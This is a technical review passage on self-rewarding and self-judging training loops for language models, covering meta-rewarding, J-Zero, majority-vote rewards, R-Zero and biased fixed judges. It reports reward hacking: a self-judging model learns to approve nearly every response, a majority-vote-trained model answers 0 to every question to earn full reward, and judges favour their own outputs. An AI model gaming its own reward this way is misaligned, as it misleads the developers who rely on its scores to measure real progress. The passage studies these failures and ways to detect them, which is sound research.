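Self-rewarding trains the model on pairs of answers and never on pairs of verdicts. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, argue that this neglect of judging is why such loops saturate quickly. They gave the model a third role, the meta-judge, which decides which of two judgements is better. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each round went like this:

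1. The model writes seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts.
2. It marks every answer 11 times, and the average marks determine a preference pair of answers.
3. For each prompt, it takes the answer whose marks varied most. Acting as the meta-judge, it compares the 11 judgements of that answer in pairs and in both orders.
4. The judgements that did best and worst form a second preference pair, and the model trains on both sorts of pair by DPO.

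Wu and colleagues also tried to stop answers from growing longer. When several answers scored close to the top, they chose the shortest as the winner, and when several scored close to the bottom, they chose the longest as the loser. This kept the average answer at around 2,000 characters. They report a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which adjusts statistically for the advantage of length. For comparison, they ran self-rewarding with the same control on answer length but no meta-judge.

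| Round | Self-rewarding | Meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

The paper's main result is a rise from the original model's score of 22.9% to 39.4%. Fine-tuning on the marking examples that Yuan and colleagues had built from human rankings added 2.6 points, and the loop added 14. Self-rewarding levelled off in the fourth round and meta-rewarding did not, which fits the argument that self-rewarding neglects the model's judging.

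The timing of meta-rewarding's advantage fits this explanation less well. Wu and colleagues trained the judge only in the first two rounds and trained answers alone in the last two, yet most of the advantage appeared in round four. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more difficult prompts, meta-rewarding finished at 29.1% and self-rewarding at 27.3%, each with a margin of error of about 2 points.

Direct tests of the judge gave even weaker results. On 170 pairs of answers labelled by GPT-4, the final meta-rewarding model agreed with GPT-4 57.4% of the time and the self-rewarding model 53.0%, where guessing would give 50%. In another test, each model picked its own best and worst answers from a set, and GPT-4 checked the choice. The two final models scored 64.5% and 64.4%, up from 61.7% before the loop. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the improvement did not last into the later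 rounds.

The meta-judge quickly became more biased. When two judgements gave different scores, it preferred the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Training on these choices raised the judge's average score for answers from the same original model from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good answers from better ones. The meta-judge also came to favour whichever judgement it read first. When the scores were equal, it chose the first 48% of the time in round one and 88% in round two. Wu and colleagues say that this bias limited further improvement in the third round. Their experiment suggests that a second layer of judging by the same model mostly creates another way for that model's biases to enter the training data.

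### Labels from the way an answer was made

A judge can also learn from labels that don't come from a judge. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) infers which of two answers is better from how the models produced them. It trains three models in a loop. The Challenger writes tasks and earns more reward when the Solver, which generates the answers, does badly on them. The Solver trains to get higher scores from the Judge on these tasks. The Judge then trains on new pairs of answers, using the same loss as an ordinary reward model.

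Half of these pairs contain one answer by the Solver and one by the Challenger to the same task. The Solver's answer counts as better because the Challenger has trained only to write tasks. In the other half, the Challenger splits the task into three to five subtasks, the Solver answers each, and the Challenger combines the results. The combined answer counts as better than one the Solver wrote in a single attempt. Chu and colleagues took this method of splitting tasks from iterated amplification, and they use it to show the Judge answers slightly better than the Solver can yet produce alone.

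To check how often these labels are right, Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8, which was not part of the loop, compare the answers in each pair. In the first round it picked the Solver's answer over the Challenger's in 87.9% of comparisons. This figure fell to about 66% over ten rounds, as the tasks became too hard for either model to answer well. The combined answers won only 21.1% of comparisons in the first round and fewer than half in each of the next two, but they reached 70% to 80% once the Solver could handle the subtasks.

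Chu and colleagues describe the two sorts of label as complementary, one reliable early and the other late. But the Judge trained on equal numbers of both throughout, so only about 55% of its training labels agreed with Opus in the first round, barely above chance. Agreement rose to around 70% by the later rounds.

The results still favour training the Judge. Chu and colleagues started both the Challenger and the Solver from Qwen3-4B-Base and compared a Judge that kept learning with a frozen one, and they also tried a smaller Judge. The scores below are averages over benchmarks with checkable answers and over open-ended ones such as AlpacaEval 2.

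| Judge | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| 8B, frozen | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| 8B, learning | 54.4 | 20.8 |
| 3B, frozen | 52.1 | 19.6 |
| 3B, learning | 52.6 | 22.3 |

With the 8B Judge, the Solver trained with a frozen Judge and the one trained with a learning Judge stayed close for three rounds. The first then levelled off, while the second kept improving until training ended after the tenth round. Two earlier methods without a learning judge peaked at the second round. Ten rounds of steady improvement is far more than self-rewarding or meta-rewarding achieved, and it is the best evidence so far that a changing judge can delay saturation.

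However, most of the gain on checkable tasks and more than half of the gain on open-ended ones came without any change in the Judge. Chu and colleagues attribute the plateau to the Solver reaching the frozen Judge's limit. The 3B results don't fit that explanation well, because the Solver got further on open-ended tasks with the smaller frozen Judge than with the larger one. By contrast, when the Challenger and Solver began as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training, the loop added only 1.9 points on checkable tasks and 0.4 on open-ended ones. Some of the larger gains may therefore be the ordinary benefit of giving a base model its first post-training.

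The Judge also improved on RM-Bench, which is unrelated to the loop and tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers. Its accuracy rose from 92.6% to just under 94%. Nearly all of the improvement was on hard pairs, in which the better answer has the plainer style. Accuracy on these rose from 85.1% to 89.9%, while accuracy on easy pairs fell by less than a point. The Judge could have fitted its training labels just by learning to recognise the Solver's style or the fuller look of a combined answer, but that shortcut would not have helped it prefer the plainer answer in the hard pairs.

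The paper's title describes the method as starting "from Zero Data", which is true of the tasks and labels inside the loop but not of the Judge. The Judge began as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model already trained on a large collection of curated preferences. J-Zero therefore shows a strong judge being kept up to date with a changing generator, which is a different and easier test than building a judge from nothing.

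### When the judge learns to approve everything

J-Zero keeps the Judge's weights separate from the Solver's. Sharing weights between the two saves memory and removes the need for an outside judge, but it also makes cheating easy, as Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) found in *Soft-SVeRL*. They trained Cohere's Command R7B on prompts with explicit requirements, such as writing exactly three bullet points. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, turned each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Command R7B answered these questions about its own responses, and its reward depended on the share it answered "yes".

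A program can check requirements of this sort, which gives a true score. On IFEval, a benchmark of 541 such prompts, the model's score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% after 400 training steps, although its own measure of reward improved. Dash and colleagues call this always-yes collapse, in which the judge approves almost every response on almost every item, whether or not the response meets the requirement.

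A little calculus shows why sharing weights is dangerous. Let $\theta$ stand for the shared weights, $\pi_\theta(y)$ for the probability that the model writes response $y$, and $\rho_\theta(y)$ for the reward it then gives itself. The average reward changes with the weights as

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\rho_\theta(y)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\rho_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\,\rho_\theta(y)\big]$$

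The left-hand term of the sum makes high-scoring responses more likely, while the right-hand term raises the model's scores without changing its responses. The right-hand term disappears if a separate, frozen judge does the scoring, because changing the generator's weights cannot change the judge's scores. Suppose half of a model's responses are good, and it approves 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Its average reward is 0.5. If it starts approving everything, the average reward doubles to 1 with no change in the responses. Every response to a prompt then earns the same reward, so training no longer favors some responses over others.

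A further cause, according to Dash and colleagues, is that the responses a model produces most easily are often the ones it is most likely to overrate. When the same model also acts as the judge, it scores only those responses.

To remedy this, the model votes on each checklist item several times, which makes the reward less noisy. It also trains as a judge, both on items with known correct labels and on its own recent responses where the votes were clear enough. A penalty makes it less likely to vote "yes" on items that received at least one "yes" vote in responses that failed the checklist overall. The penalty needs careful tuning because too much of it also suppresses correct "yes" votes.

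With known labels, three votes and a strong penalty, the model reached 74.8% on IFEval. Weakening the penalty raised this to 75.6%, adding the model's own recent responses raised it to 76.3%, and using eight votes instead of three raised it to 77.0%, about 3 points above the model's starting score. These runs lasted only 100 steps, while the collapse took 400 to become fully visible, so it is unclear how long the remedy holds.

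The correct labels probably account for a good deal of the 3-point gain in the stabilised runs. When Dash and colleagues trained the model for 200 steps with a frozen copy of itself as the judge, it finished at 73.8%, almost exactly where it began. An outside judge helped much more. The model reached 84.2% after 500 steps with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B marking the same checklists, and 88.9% with a program that checked the requirements exactly.

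Self-rewarding also uses one set of weights to write and score answers, but Yuan and colleagues saw no collapse. In their loop, the model scores all the answers before training begins, and DPO then changes only which answers it is likely to write, so the round doesn't reward generous scoring. Meta-rewarding does train the scoring, and its drift towards scores of 5 looks like a milder case of the same problem.

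### How much of the reported gain is real

Most of the open-ended results above depend on another AI judge. GPT-4 scored the self-rewarding and meta-rewarding models on AlpacaEval 2, and Qwen3.6-27B and a Gemma model did the scoring in J-Zero. Such scores can mislead in two main ways. Researchers may pick the best of several noisy results, which can look good by chance, or the outside judge may share the biases of the judge used in training and make the same mistakes.

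The effect of chance is called the winner's curse. Suppose a developer tests four equally good versions of a system on 16 questions, and each would get half of all such questions right. Each score has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the four scores will be about 13 points above the true level on average. With 256 questions, the excess is about 3 points. In a loop that keeps whichever version scores best, this excess looks like progress.

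*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured how much a loop's score overstates its accuracy on new questions. In these loops, a small Qwen model rewrites its own instructions while its weights stay fixed. It proposes four rewrites at a time and keeps the best one if it beats the current version on a small set of questions. Fixed rules do the scoring, so no AI judge can distort the result. Hu and Tang compared the final score on those questions with accuracy on 600 others that the loop had never used. The score was 13 to 20 points too high when the loop used 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points too high when it used 256. On one task, sorting customers' banking queries, the 16-question score rose by 12.5 points while accuracy on the unused questions fell slightly.

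Better software did not remove the problem. GEPA is a popular tool for optimising instructions. When it started from an already strong program and used 16 questions, its reported gains on two tasks were 25 points, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. An easy fix is to score the first and last versions on 64 questions not used in the loop. In Hu and Tang's runs, this removed the bias on average and cut the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still large compared with many gains reported in papers.

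Researchers who run training loops have similar chances to pick a lucky result. Chu and colleagues stopped each method when its benchmark scores began to fall and reported the last version before the drop. Wu and colleagues compared several length settings on the same benchmark they used for their headline figure. Both teams had few options to choose from and tested on hundreds of prompts, so the inflation is probably closer to a point or two than to the figures for 16 questions.

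More questions do nothing about shared bias, which Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) describe in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* with a single coefficient, $\lambda$. Let $b(S)$ be the amount by which the judge in the loop systematically overrates system $S$. If the examiner's own systematic error is $\lambda\,b(S)$, then on average

$$\text{measured gain}-\text{true gain}=\lambda\,\big(b(S_{\text{final}})-b(S_{\text{start}})\big)$$

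When $\lambda=0$, the examiner's errors are unrelated to the judge's, and the measured gain is right on average. When $\lambda=1$, using the examiner is equivalent to using the same judge again. If a loop truly improves a model by 5 points, and longer answers earn it another 10 undeserved points from its judge, an examiner with $\lambda=0.6$ would report a gain of 11 points. This overstatement grows with training, because the loop steers the generator towards whatever its judge overrates. Length control on AlpacaEval 2 corrects for one known shared bias but not for the others.

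Self-preference is another likely source of shared bias. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that language models favour their own answers even when marking against objective criteria. In a self-rewarding loop, the model compares only its own answers with each other, so a bonus it gave equally to all of them would cancel out. But if it gave a larger bonus to answers more typical of it, the loop would reward it for becoming more like itself. An examiner derived from the same model could share this bias.

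Choosing an examiner from a different developer doesn't guarantee a low $\lambda$. Chen and colleagues describe a self-play experiment by Zhou in which a model's own judge approved 72% of the model's answers at first and 94% later, while the share that exactly matched a hidden answer key stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers, as did a strict panel of three. In another study, researchers developed a proof-writing system and its graders together, and the panel that marked the proofs included the system's own grader. With that grader's marks excluded, the system did no better than a version designed by people (4.03 against 4.08).

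The only way to estimate $\lambda$ is to compare the judge with a reference whose errors are unrelated to the judge's. Chen and colleagues suggest a program that checks the property in question, a panel of experts whose agreement is known, or a fixed set of labelled answers. The same reference is also needed when the judge changes between rounds, because scores from different rounds are then no longer on the same scale. In meta-rewarding, for example, the average score for answers from one unchanged model rose by more than half a point.

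Showing that a later judge is better for training takes a different experiment, which Chen and colleagues call a swap test. For these loops, a swap test would train two identical copies of one generator with equal budgets, one against an early judge and one against a late judge, and then compare them on fresh tasks. J-Zero's comparison with a frozen Judge is close to this. It shows that letting the Judge learn helps over a whole run, but the two Solvers soon differ, so it can't isolate how much a later Judge would help if both Solvers started from the same point.

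Few researchers run such tests. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies, available by October 2026, that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 60% tested the final system on tasks that had played no part in selection, and 22% repeated the whole loop at least twice and checked the outcomes independently. An AI assistant did most of the classification. Human coders who checked a random sample were stricter, and their figures for that sample were 45% and 14%. Of the 26 studies that claimed to have improved the improvement process itself, 4 had run a swap test with matched budgets.

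## Models rewarded for agreeing with themselves

A model can also supply its own reward without acting as a judge. Many maths and science questions have a short final answer, so a program can collect a model's answers to the same question and count them. The most common answer then serves as the answer key, and training rewards every solution that ends in it. A vote over many attempts is usually right more often than a single attempt, so training on the vote can make single attempts more accurate. But the reward measures only agreement, so when the most common answer is wrong, training rewards the wrong solutions.

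### Reward by majority vote

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used such votes as the reward in reinforcement learning. In each training step, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 questions. A solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer was the most common one for that question, and 0 otherwise. The next step counted the updated model's votes, so the judge changed hundreds of times in a run, compared with two or three times in self-rewarding.

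He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out the effect on a single question. Let $p$ be the share of the model's solutions that end in the leading answer. If a round of training reaches the best solution of the usual objective, with $\beta$ as the price of moving away from the previous model, the new share is

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+(1-p)}$$

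In other words, each round multiplies the odds of the leading answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, whether or not that answer is right.

Suppose a model trains on two questions, and $\beta$ is about 1.44, so the odds double every round. On question A, the right answer leads with 50% of the solutions. On question B, a wrong answer leads with 40%, the right answer has 30%, and the rest are scattered.

| Rounds | A: right answer | B: leading wrong answer | B: right answer | Average reward | Average accuracy |
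|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 30% | 45% | 40% |
| 1 | 67% | 57% | 21% | 62% | 44% |
| 2 | 80% | 73% | 14% | 76% | 47% |
| 3 | 89% | 84% | 8% | 87% | 48% |
| 5 | 97% | 96% | 2% | 96% | 50% |

The reward more than doubles, while accuracy rises by 10 points and can go no higher, because the right answer was the model's most common answer on only one of the two questions. On question B, the model used to give the right answer 30% of the time, and after training it almost never does.

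The reward on question B also gets less accurate. At the start, 70% of the solutions receive the wrong reward, because the 40% that end in the leading wrong answer earn 1 and the 30% that are right earn 0. After three rounds, 92% receive the wrong reward. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trace the instability of these methods to this excess reward for confident mistakes. In a controlled test on arithmetic problems, they corrupted correct rewards and found that, for the same total amount of error, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than withholding reward from right ones.

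### Early gains and sudden collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with extra pretraining on mathematics, separately on three collections of problems: 12,000 from MATH; 919 from past papers of AIME, an American school contest; and 17,398 from DAPO, mostly competition problems. They tested the model on three other sets of contest problems. Accuracy peaked at about double the original model's with each training collection.

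With the MATH and AIME problems, peak accuracy matched that of training on true labels, within statistical error. With DAPO, accuracy at first rose about as fast as with true labels. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the level that true labels eventually reached, and then fell sharply. With true labels, accuracy kept improving slowly after that point.

As accuracy fell, the model's reward for agreement and its KL divergence from the original model both suddenly jumped. Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs and found nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. The model trained on MATH also collapsed when they continued training it for more than two passes through the problems.

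Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found a less garbled version of this behaviour. They trained Qwen2.5-3B by majority vote on science questions and examined its solutions at step 846. One question asked how to prepare a sugar solution of a given strength. The model correctly calculated that the solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. Another asked for the top speed of a wheel, and the model derived the right formula but again answered 0. All of its solutions agreed on 0, so it earned full reward. Rahman and colleagues print only these two cases but report that the model gave this answer whatever the question.

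This collapse goes beyond what happens in the table, where the answer to question A always stays right. Here the leading answer changed, even on questions the model could solve. Giving the same answer to every question earns the full reward and is easier to learn than the science needed to answer correctly. The model can find this strategy because it uses the same weights for all questions, so a habit that raises agreement on some can spread to the others.

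### Sharpening what the model already prefers

He and colleagues prove a general version of the pattern in the table. They assume that the leading answer to a question never changes and that every update increases its share. The share then approaches 100%, and the final model writes only solutions that end in that answer. The same sharpening can occur when models filter their own answers, and it adds no knowledge of which answers are right.

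The theorem alone predicts that accuracy will plateau at the level a majority vote of the original model would have reached. If the model instead comes to give the same answer to every question, the first assumption no longer holds.

He et al. extend the analysis to rewards based on a model's confidence, such as the probability it assigns to its own solution. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five rewards of this general type, including majority vote, and accuracy rose and then fell in nearly every setting they tried. How the outputs failed depended on the reward. Rewarding the total probability of a solution made solutions very short, since every extra word lowers the total. Rewarding low average uncertainty produced repetitive text, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Even the most stable settings collapsed at about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

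Whether sharpening helps depends on how well the model's confidence correlates with correctness. To test this, researchers trained the model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, using a confidence reward. Its preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, it kept its original answer and became more confident in it.

The amount of data mattered too. With 32 or 128 training problems, majority-vote training stayed stable for 600 steps, but with 512 or more the model learned to exploit the reward. Shafayat and colleagues had also seen no collapse when their model trained on the 30 AIME problems from 2024. They suggest that once all the model's solutions to a problem agree, they earn the same reward, so training on that problem stops changing the model. A large collection would keep supplying problems on which the solutions still disagree,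 so the pressure to give the same answer to every problem would continue.

He and colleagues also propose an indicator called the model collapse step, the training step at which the accuracy of the model's self-assigned rewards drops below 1%. Among seven models, those that took longer to collapse gained more from ordinary training on true labels. Finding this step took less than a fifth of the computation of that training, so the indicator could help a developer choose a starting model. It is less useful as a warning during a run, because it registers only after the collapse. Measuring the accuracy of the rewards also requires true labels, although the paper describes the indicator as needing none.

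### A guarantee of confidence, not correctness

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a more optimistic theory. They prove that repeated self-rewarding brings a model to a stable state even from a poor start. Despite the name, the reward in their analysis doesn't come from a model scoring answers under a marking instruction. It is the log-probability that the current model $\pi_t$ assigns to its own response:

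$$r_t(y\mid x)=\log \pi_t(y\mid x)$$

Substituting this into the solution of the RLHF objective, with $\pi_t$ as the starting model, gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

With $\beta=1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%. If a prompt has three possible responses with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, the first rises to 47%, then 61%, then 83%. This is sharpening again, and the first response gains only because it started with the highest probability.

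Fu and colleagues' main theorem covers the realistic case in which each round uses a limited sample of $n$ pairs of responses. Let $y_T^*(x)$ be the response to prompt $x$ that the model finds likeliest after $T$ rounds. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the theorem states that with high probability

$$\Pr_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^*(x)\mid x)\le 1-\delta\big]\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}}+\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}\right)$$

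The left-hand side is the share of prompts on which the model still gives its favourite response a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. On the right, $\kappa_0$ measures the model's initial uncertainty as the average of one over the probability of the favourite response, so it equals 4 if that probability is always 25%. Its effect shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and the remaining error shrinks as the sample grows. By contrast, Fu and colleagues show that when $\kappa_0$ is about as large as the sample, there are cases in which any one-round method fails on a constant share of prompts.

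Across all prompts and rounds, $c$ is the model's lowest confidence in its top response, and $\gamma$ is that response's smallest lead over the runner-up. The theorem requires both constants to stay above zero throughout training, so it assumes some of the stability it is meant to explain.

The bound does not depend on whether answers are correct, so a model that answers 0 to every question with complete confidence satisfies it perfectly. Fu and colleagues describe the result as a safeguard against collapse, but it protects only against a model remaining unsure of its own answers. The models that Shafayat and Rahman trained were instead too sure of theirs.

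### Why wrong votes can still help

The strongest evidence in favour of majority-vote rewards comes from Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. They argue that the effect of a vote can't be judged one question at a time, because each training step adds up the changes suggested by a whole batch of questions and applies the total to one set of weights. In typical batches, a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the resulting change in the model's output on that question, so a wrong vote has little effect there. Wrong votes do harm if many of them push the weights in the same direction.

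Some geometry shows how large the difference can be. Treat each question's contribution as an arrow of length 1, and let $\rho$ be the average cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 if they all point the same way and 0 if their directions are unrelated. The sum of $B$ arrows then has length

$$\sqrt{B\big(1+(B-1)\rho\big)}$$

For true labels, Wilson and colleagues measured a $\rho$ of about 0.022 on questions where the vote was usually right. Even this small value gives a batch of 256 questions a total length of about 41. Suppose a quarter of the votes are wrong, and each adds an error of length 1. If the 64 errors point in unrelated directions, they add up to a length of 8, and the batch still moves the model mostly in the right direction. If they all point the same way, they add up to 64 and outweigh the signal.

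Wilson and colleagues found that the errors in real votes were nearly unrelated. In five models from the Qwen and Llama families, they computed one update from majority votes and another from true labels, using the same solutions. After they corrected for noise from the limited sample of questions, the cosine similarity between the two updates was within about 0.01 of 1 in every model.

They also deliberately corrupted the true labels. When they reversed 20% of the rewards at random, the expected update still pointed in the right direction, but when they chose the same proportion by a rule based on solution length, the corrected cosine fell to 0.29. When the rule reversed about 31%, the update pointed slightly away from the correct one. Majority votes gave 7.5% of the solutions in this test the wrong reward, but these errors were scattered, and the corrected cosine was 0.997.

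This explains a result that sharpening alone can't. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on majority votes, then tested it on 66 hard problems that were not in the training set and on which the original model's majority answer was wrong. After 20 training steps, the majority answer was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as chance variation in the vote would produce. Earlier, He and colleagues had seen a more extreme form of this transfer, in which a model improved on contest problems after training on 32 questions for which nearly all the majority votes were wrong.

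True labels still produced a better model. The table shows Wilson and colleagues' results on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, after 20 steps.

| Reward | Gain in accuracy of one answer | Gain in accuracy of a 64-answer vote |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 23.7 points | 2.6 points |
| True labels | 26.2 points | 9.9 points |

Majority-vote training achieved about nine tenths of the gain on single answers but only about a quarter of the gain in the vote. It mostly taught the model to give on its first attempt an answer that a vote would already have found. The vote also determines which answers are rewarded, so its slow improvement limits what later rounds can add.

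These runs were short. They had far fewer updates than Shafayat and colleagues' model had received at its peak on DAPO, though the number of questions was not far below (about 5,000, from 20 steps of 256, compared with 6,400 to 9,600). There were already signs of trouble, as errors accumulated over nine steps slightly faster than unrelated errors would. By step 20, the gap between the model's reward and its true accuracy had grown from 9 points to 15, whereas it hardly changed in the run with true labels.

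Wilson and colleagues expect majority votes to fail when many questions share the same error. A habit of answering 0 is an extreme case, and no batch is large enough to average it out. Their measurements explain the early gains well but don't show how scattered mistakes turn into a shared one.

### Models that also write the questions

A loop can remove the last outside input by having a model write the questions as well. R-Zero, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a Challenger to write questions and a Solver to answer them, much like J-Zero, but uses the Solver's majority vote in place of a separate judge. If a share $\hat p$ of the Solver's answers to a question agree with the commonest one, the Challenger's basic reward is

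$$1-2\left|\hat p-\tfrac12\right|$$

The reward is highest when half the answers agree, so the Challenger learns to write questions that are hard but not impossible for the Solver. But a split vote is a less reliable label than a near-unanimous one, so the questions the Solver could learn the most from are also the ones most likely to train it on a wrong answer.

In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base. Accuracy on separate test problems peaked in round 4 and began to decline clearly in round 9. Common warning signs, such as the variety of wording and the spread of rewards, fluctuated without signalling the decline.

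Wang and colleagues propose another signal, which measures how much new material each round contains. They train a small language model on the questions and answers from one round, then test how well it predicts those from the next. If $\bar\ell(D)$ is its average prediction error per word fragment on dataset $D$, the information gain in round $t$ is

$$C_t=\bar\ell(D_t)-\bar\ell(D_{t-1})$$

In the R-Zero run, $C_t$ reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Computing $C_t$ doesn't require an answer key, unlike finding He and colleagues' collapse step. But $C_t$ doesn't measure whether the new material is correct, and it isn't always a reliable measure of how new the material is. If the small model fits the earlier round perfectly, $C_t$ equals the KL divergence between the two rounds plus the change in entropy, a measure of variety. A round of new but much more uniform questions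 could therefore score zero.

Lack of variety is a problem in these loops. R-Zero penalises the Challenger for questions that share wording with others in the same batch, but *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that the Challenger can avoid this penalty in two ways. It can return to questions from earlier rounds, which the penalty doesn't cover. It can also change the story and keep the mathematics, such as by turning a puzzle about chickens and rabbits into one about cars and wheels. During training, the penalty fell while both kinds of repetition increased.

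R-Diverse keeps a record of past questions and penalises new ones that resemble them. To compare the underlying mathematics, it uses a separate model to turn each question into a short program that would solve it, then compares the programs. The Solver also revisits some old questions so that it doesn't forget them.

Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 42.6% accuracy on seven maths benchmarks before training and 49.1% with R-Zero. R-Diverse reached 50.7% after three rounds and 52.6% after five, while R-Zero stalled or declined after the third round. Averaged over maths and general reasoning, however, R-Diverse's last two rounds added only 0.4 points. More varied questions seem to postpone the plateau, but five rounds are too few to show whether a decline would follow.

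### Ways to delay the decline

The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all their test sets, so labels for 1% of the DAPO dataset were enough to choose a good stopping point. Wang and colleagues' rule needs no labels and ends training once the information gain has stayed below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds in a row.

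Training on easier questions also helps. When Shafayat and colleagues kept only the third of DAPO on which the original model's answers were most consistent, training remained stable for three passes through the data, and accuracy reached about the same level as training on the full set with true labels. This is impressive for a filter that uses no answer key, but it works by removing the hard questions, on which a model most needs a reliable judge.

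Better preparation can make a model less likely to get worse under majority-vote training. Rahman and colleagues found that this training helped only the models with extra mathematical pretraining, and that it made Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct worse. They then trained the base version of that Llama model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and fine-tuned it on solutions with the reasoning written out. Majority-vote training then improved the model substantially. It did not do so when the fine-tuning solutions omitted the reasoning, so the mathematical text alone was not enough.

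The reward can also come from a vote among several models, which makes it depend less on one model's confident mistakes. Tan and colleagues pooled the answers of several models and gave partial credit when the vote was split. They report a 6.2% improvement over the best single-model method and a result within 3.6% of training on true labels. Wilson and colleagues' reasoning implies that pooling should work best when the models make different mistakes, and much less well when they share a misconception.

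Another option is a frozen judge, with all the votes taken from the original model before training starts. Shafayat and colleagues found that this made training much more stable, with accuracy comparable to that of updated votes. But Wilson and colleagues found that frozen votes, though nearly as accurate as current ones, delivered far less of the update that true labels would have given. The two findings are compatible if training on frozen votes makes less progress at each step but can continue for longer. However, the mistakes in frozen votes stay the same for the whole run.

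## A fixed judge that makes systematic mistakes

Training the generator can't make a frozen outside judge score more leniently, but the generator has the whole training run to learn the judge's mistakes. Whether this matters depends on the kind of mistake.

### Convergence to the judge's centre

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) works out where such a loop ends for linear regression, which is simple enough to solve exactly. The model estimates a list of coefficients $\theta^\star$ from data of the form $y=x^\top\theta^\star+\xi$, where $\xi$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. It makes its first estimate from real data. In each later round, it generates synthetic data from its current estimate, the judge accepts or rejects each point, and the model makes a new estimate from the accepted points alone.

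The judge's knowledge consists of a region of radius $r$ around a point $\theta_c$, which Yi and colleagues call its "knowledge center". It accepts a data point if

$$|y-x^\top\theta_c|\le r\lVert x\rVert+\sigma_c$$

where $\sigma_c$ is an allowance for noise. The truth lies somewhere in the region, but not necessarily at the centre. The distance between the two is the judge's bias.

The simplest case is a model estimating a single unknown number. The model generates values scattered around its current estimate, and the judge accepts those inside a window. If the estimate is above the middle of the window, the judge rejects more high values than low ones, so the accepted values average less than the estimate. The next estimate is therefore closer to the middle, and the process repeats. The estimate stops moving only at the middle of the window, where the judge rejects high and low values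 equally.

Let $D_k$ be the average squared distance between the judge's centre and the model's estimate after $k$ rounds. For $p$ coefficients, with $n_k$ accepted points per coefficient in the round that follows, Yi and colleagues prove that

$$D_{k+1}\le\rho^2D_k+\frac{\rho\,p\,\sigma^2}{n_k}$$

for some $\rho$ between 0 and 1. Each round multiplies the first term by the same fraction, so the effect of the starting distance shrinks exponentially. The second term is noise from using a limited number of points, and it vanishes if that number grows without limit. The truth affects only the starting point. A stricter judge, with a smaller $r$, speeds up convergence but doesn't change the destination.

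Suppose the truth is 0, the judge's centre is 0.3, and each round halves the distance between a model's estimate and that centre. (If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a judge that accepts values within about 1.4 of its centre has roughly this effect.) The table shows three models with different starting estimates.

| Round | Starts at 1.0 | Starts at 0.1 | Starts at −1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
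| 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | −1.0 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.2 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 0.475 | 0.25 | −0.025 |
| 3 | 0.388 | 0.275 | 0.138 |
| Limit | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The same judge improves the poor model in the first column and worsens the good one in the second. The third model almost reaches the truth in round 2 and then moves away from it, although the judge has not changed.

Early gains can also come from reducing variance. An estimate based on a few real data points has random error, and pulling it towards any fixed point shrinks that error but adds bias. In the illustration, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and synthetic data is unlimited. With 20 real data points, the average squared error starts at 0.05, falls to 0.035 after one round, rises to 0.054 after two and ends at 0.09. With only 5 real points, the error starts at 0.2, so even the final 0.09 is an improvement. With 100, it starts at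 0.01 and increases from the first round.

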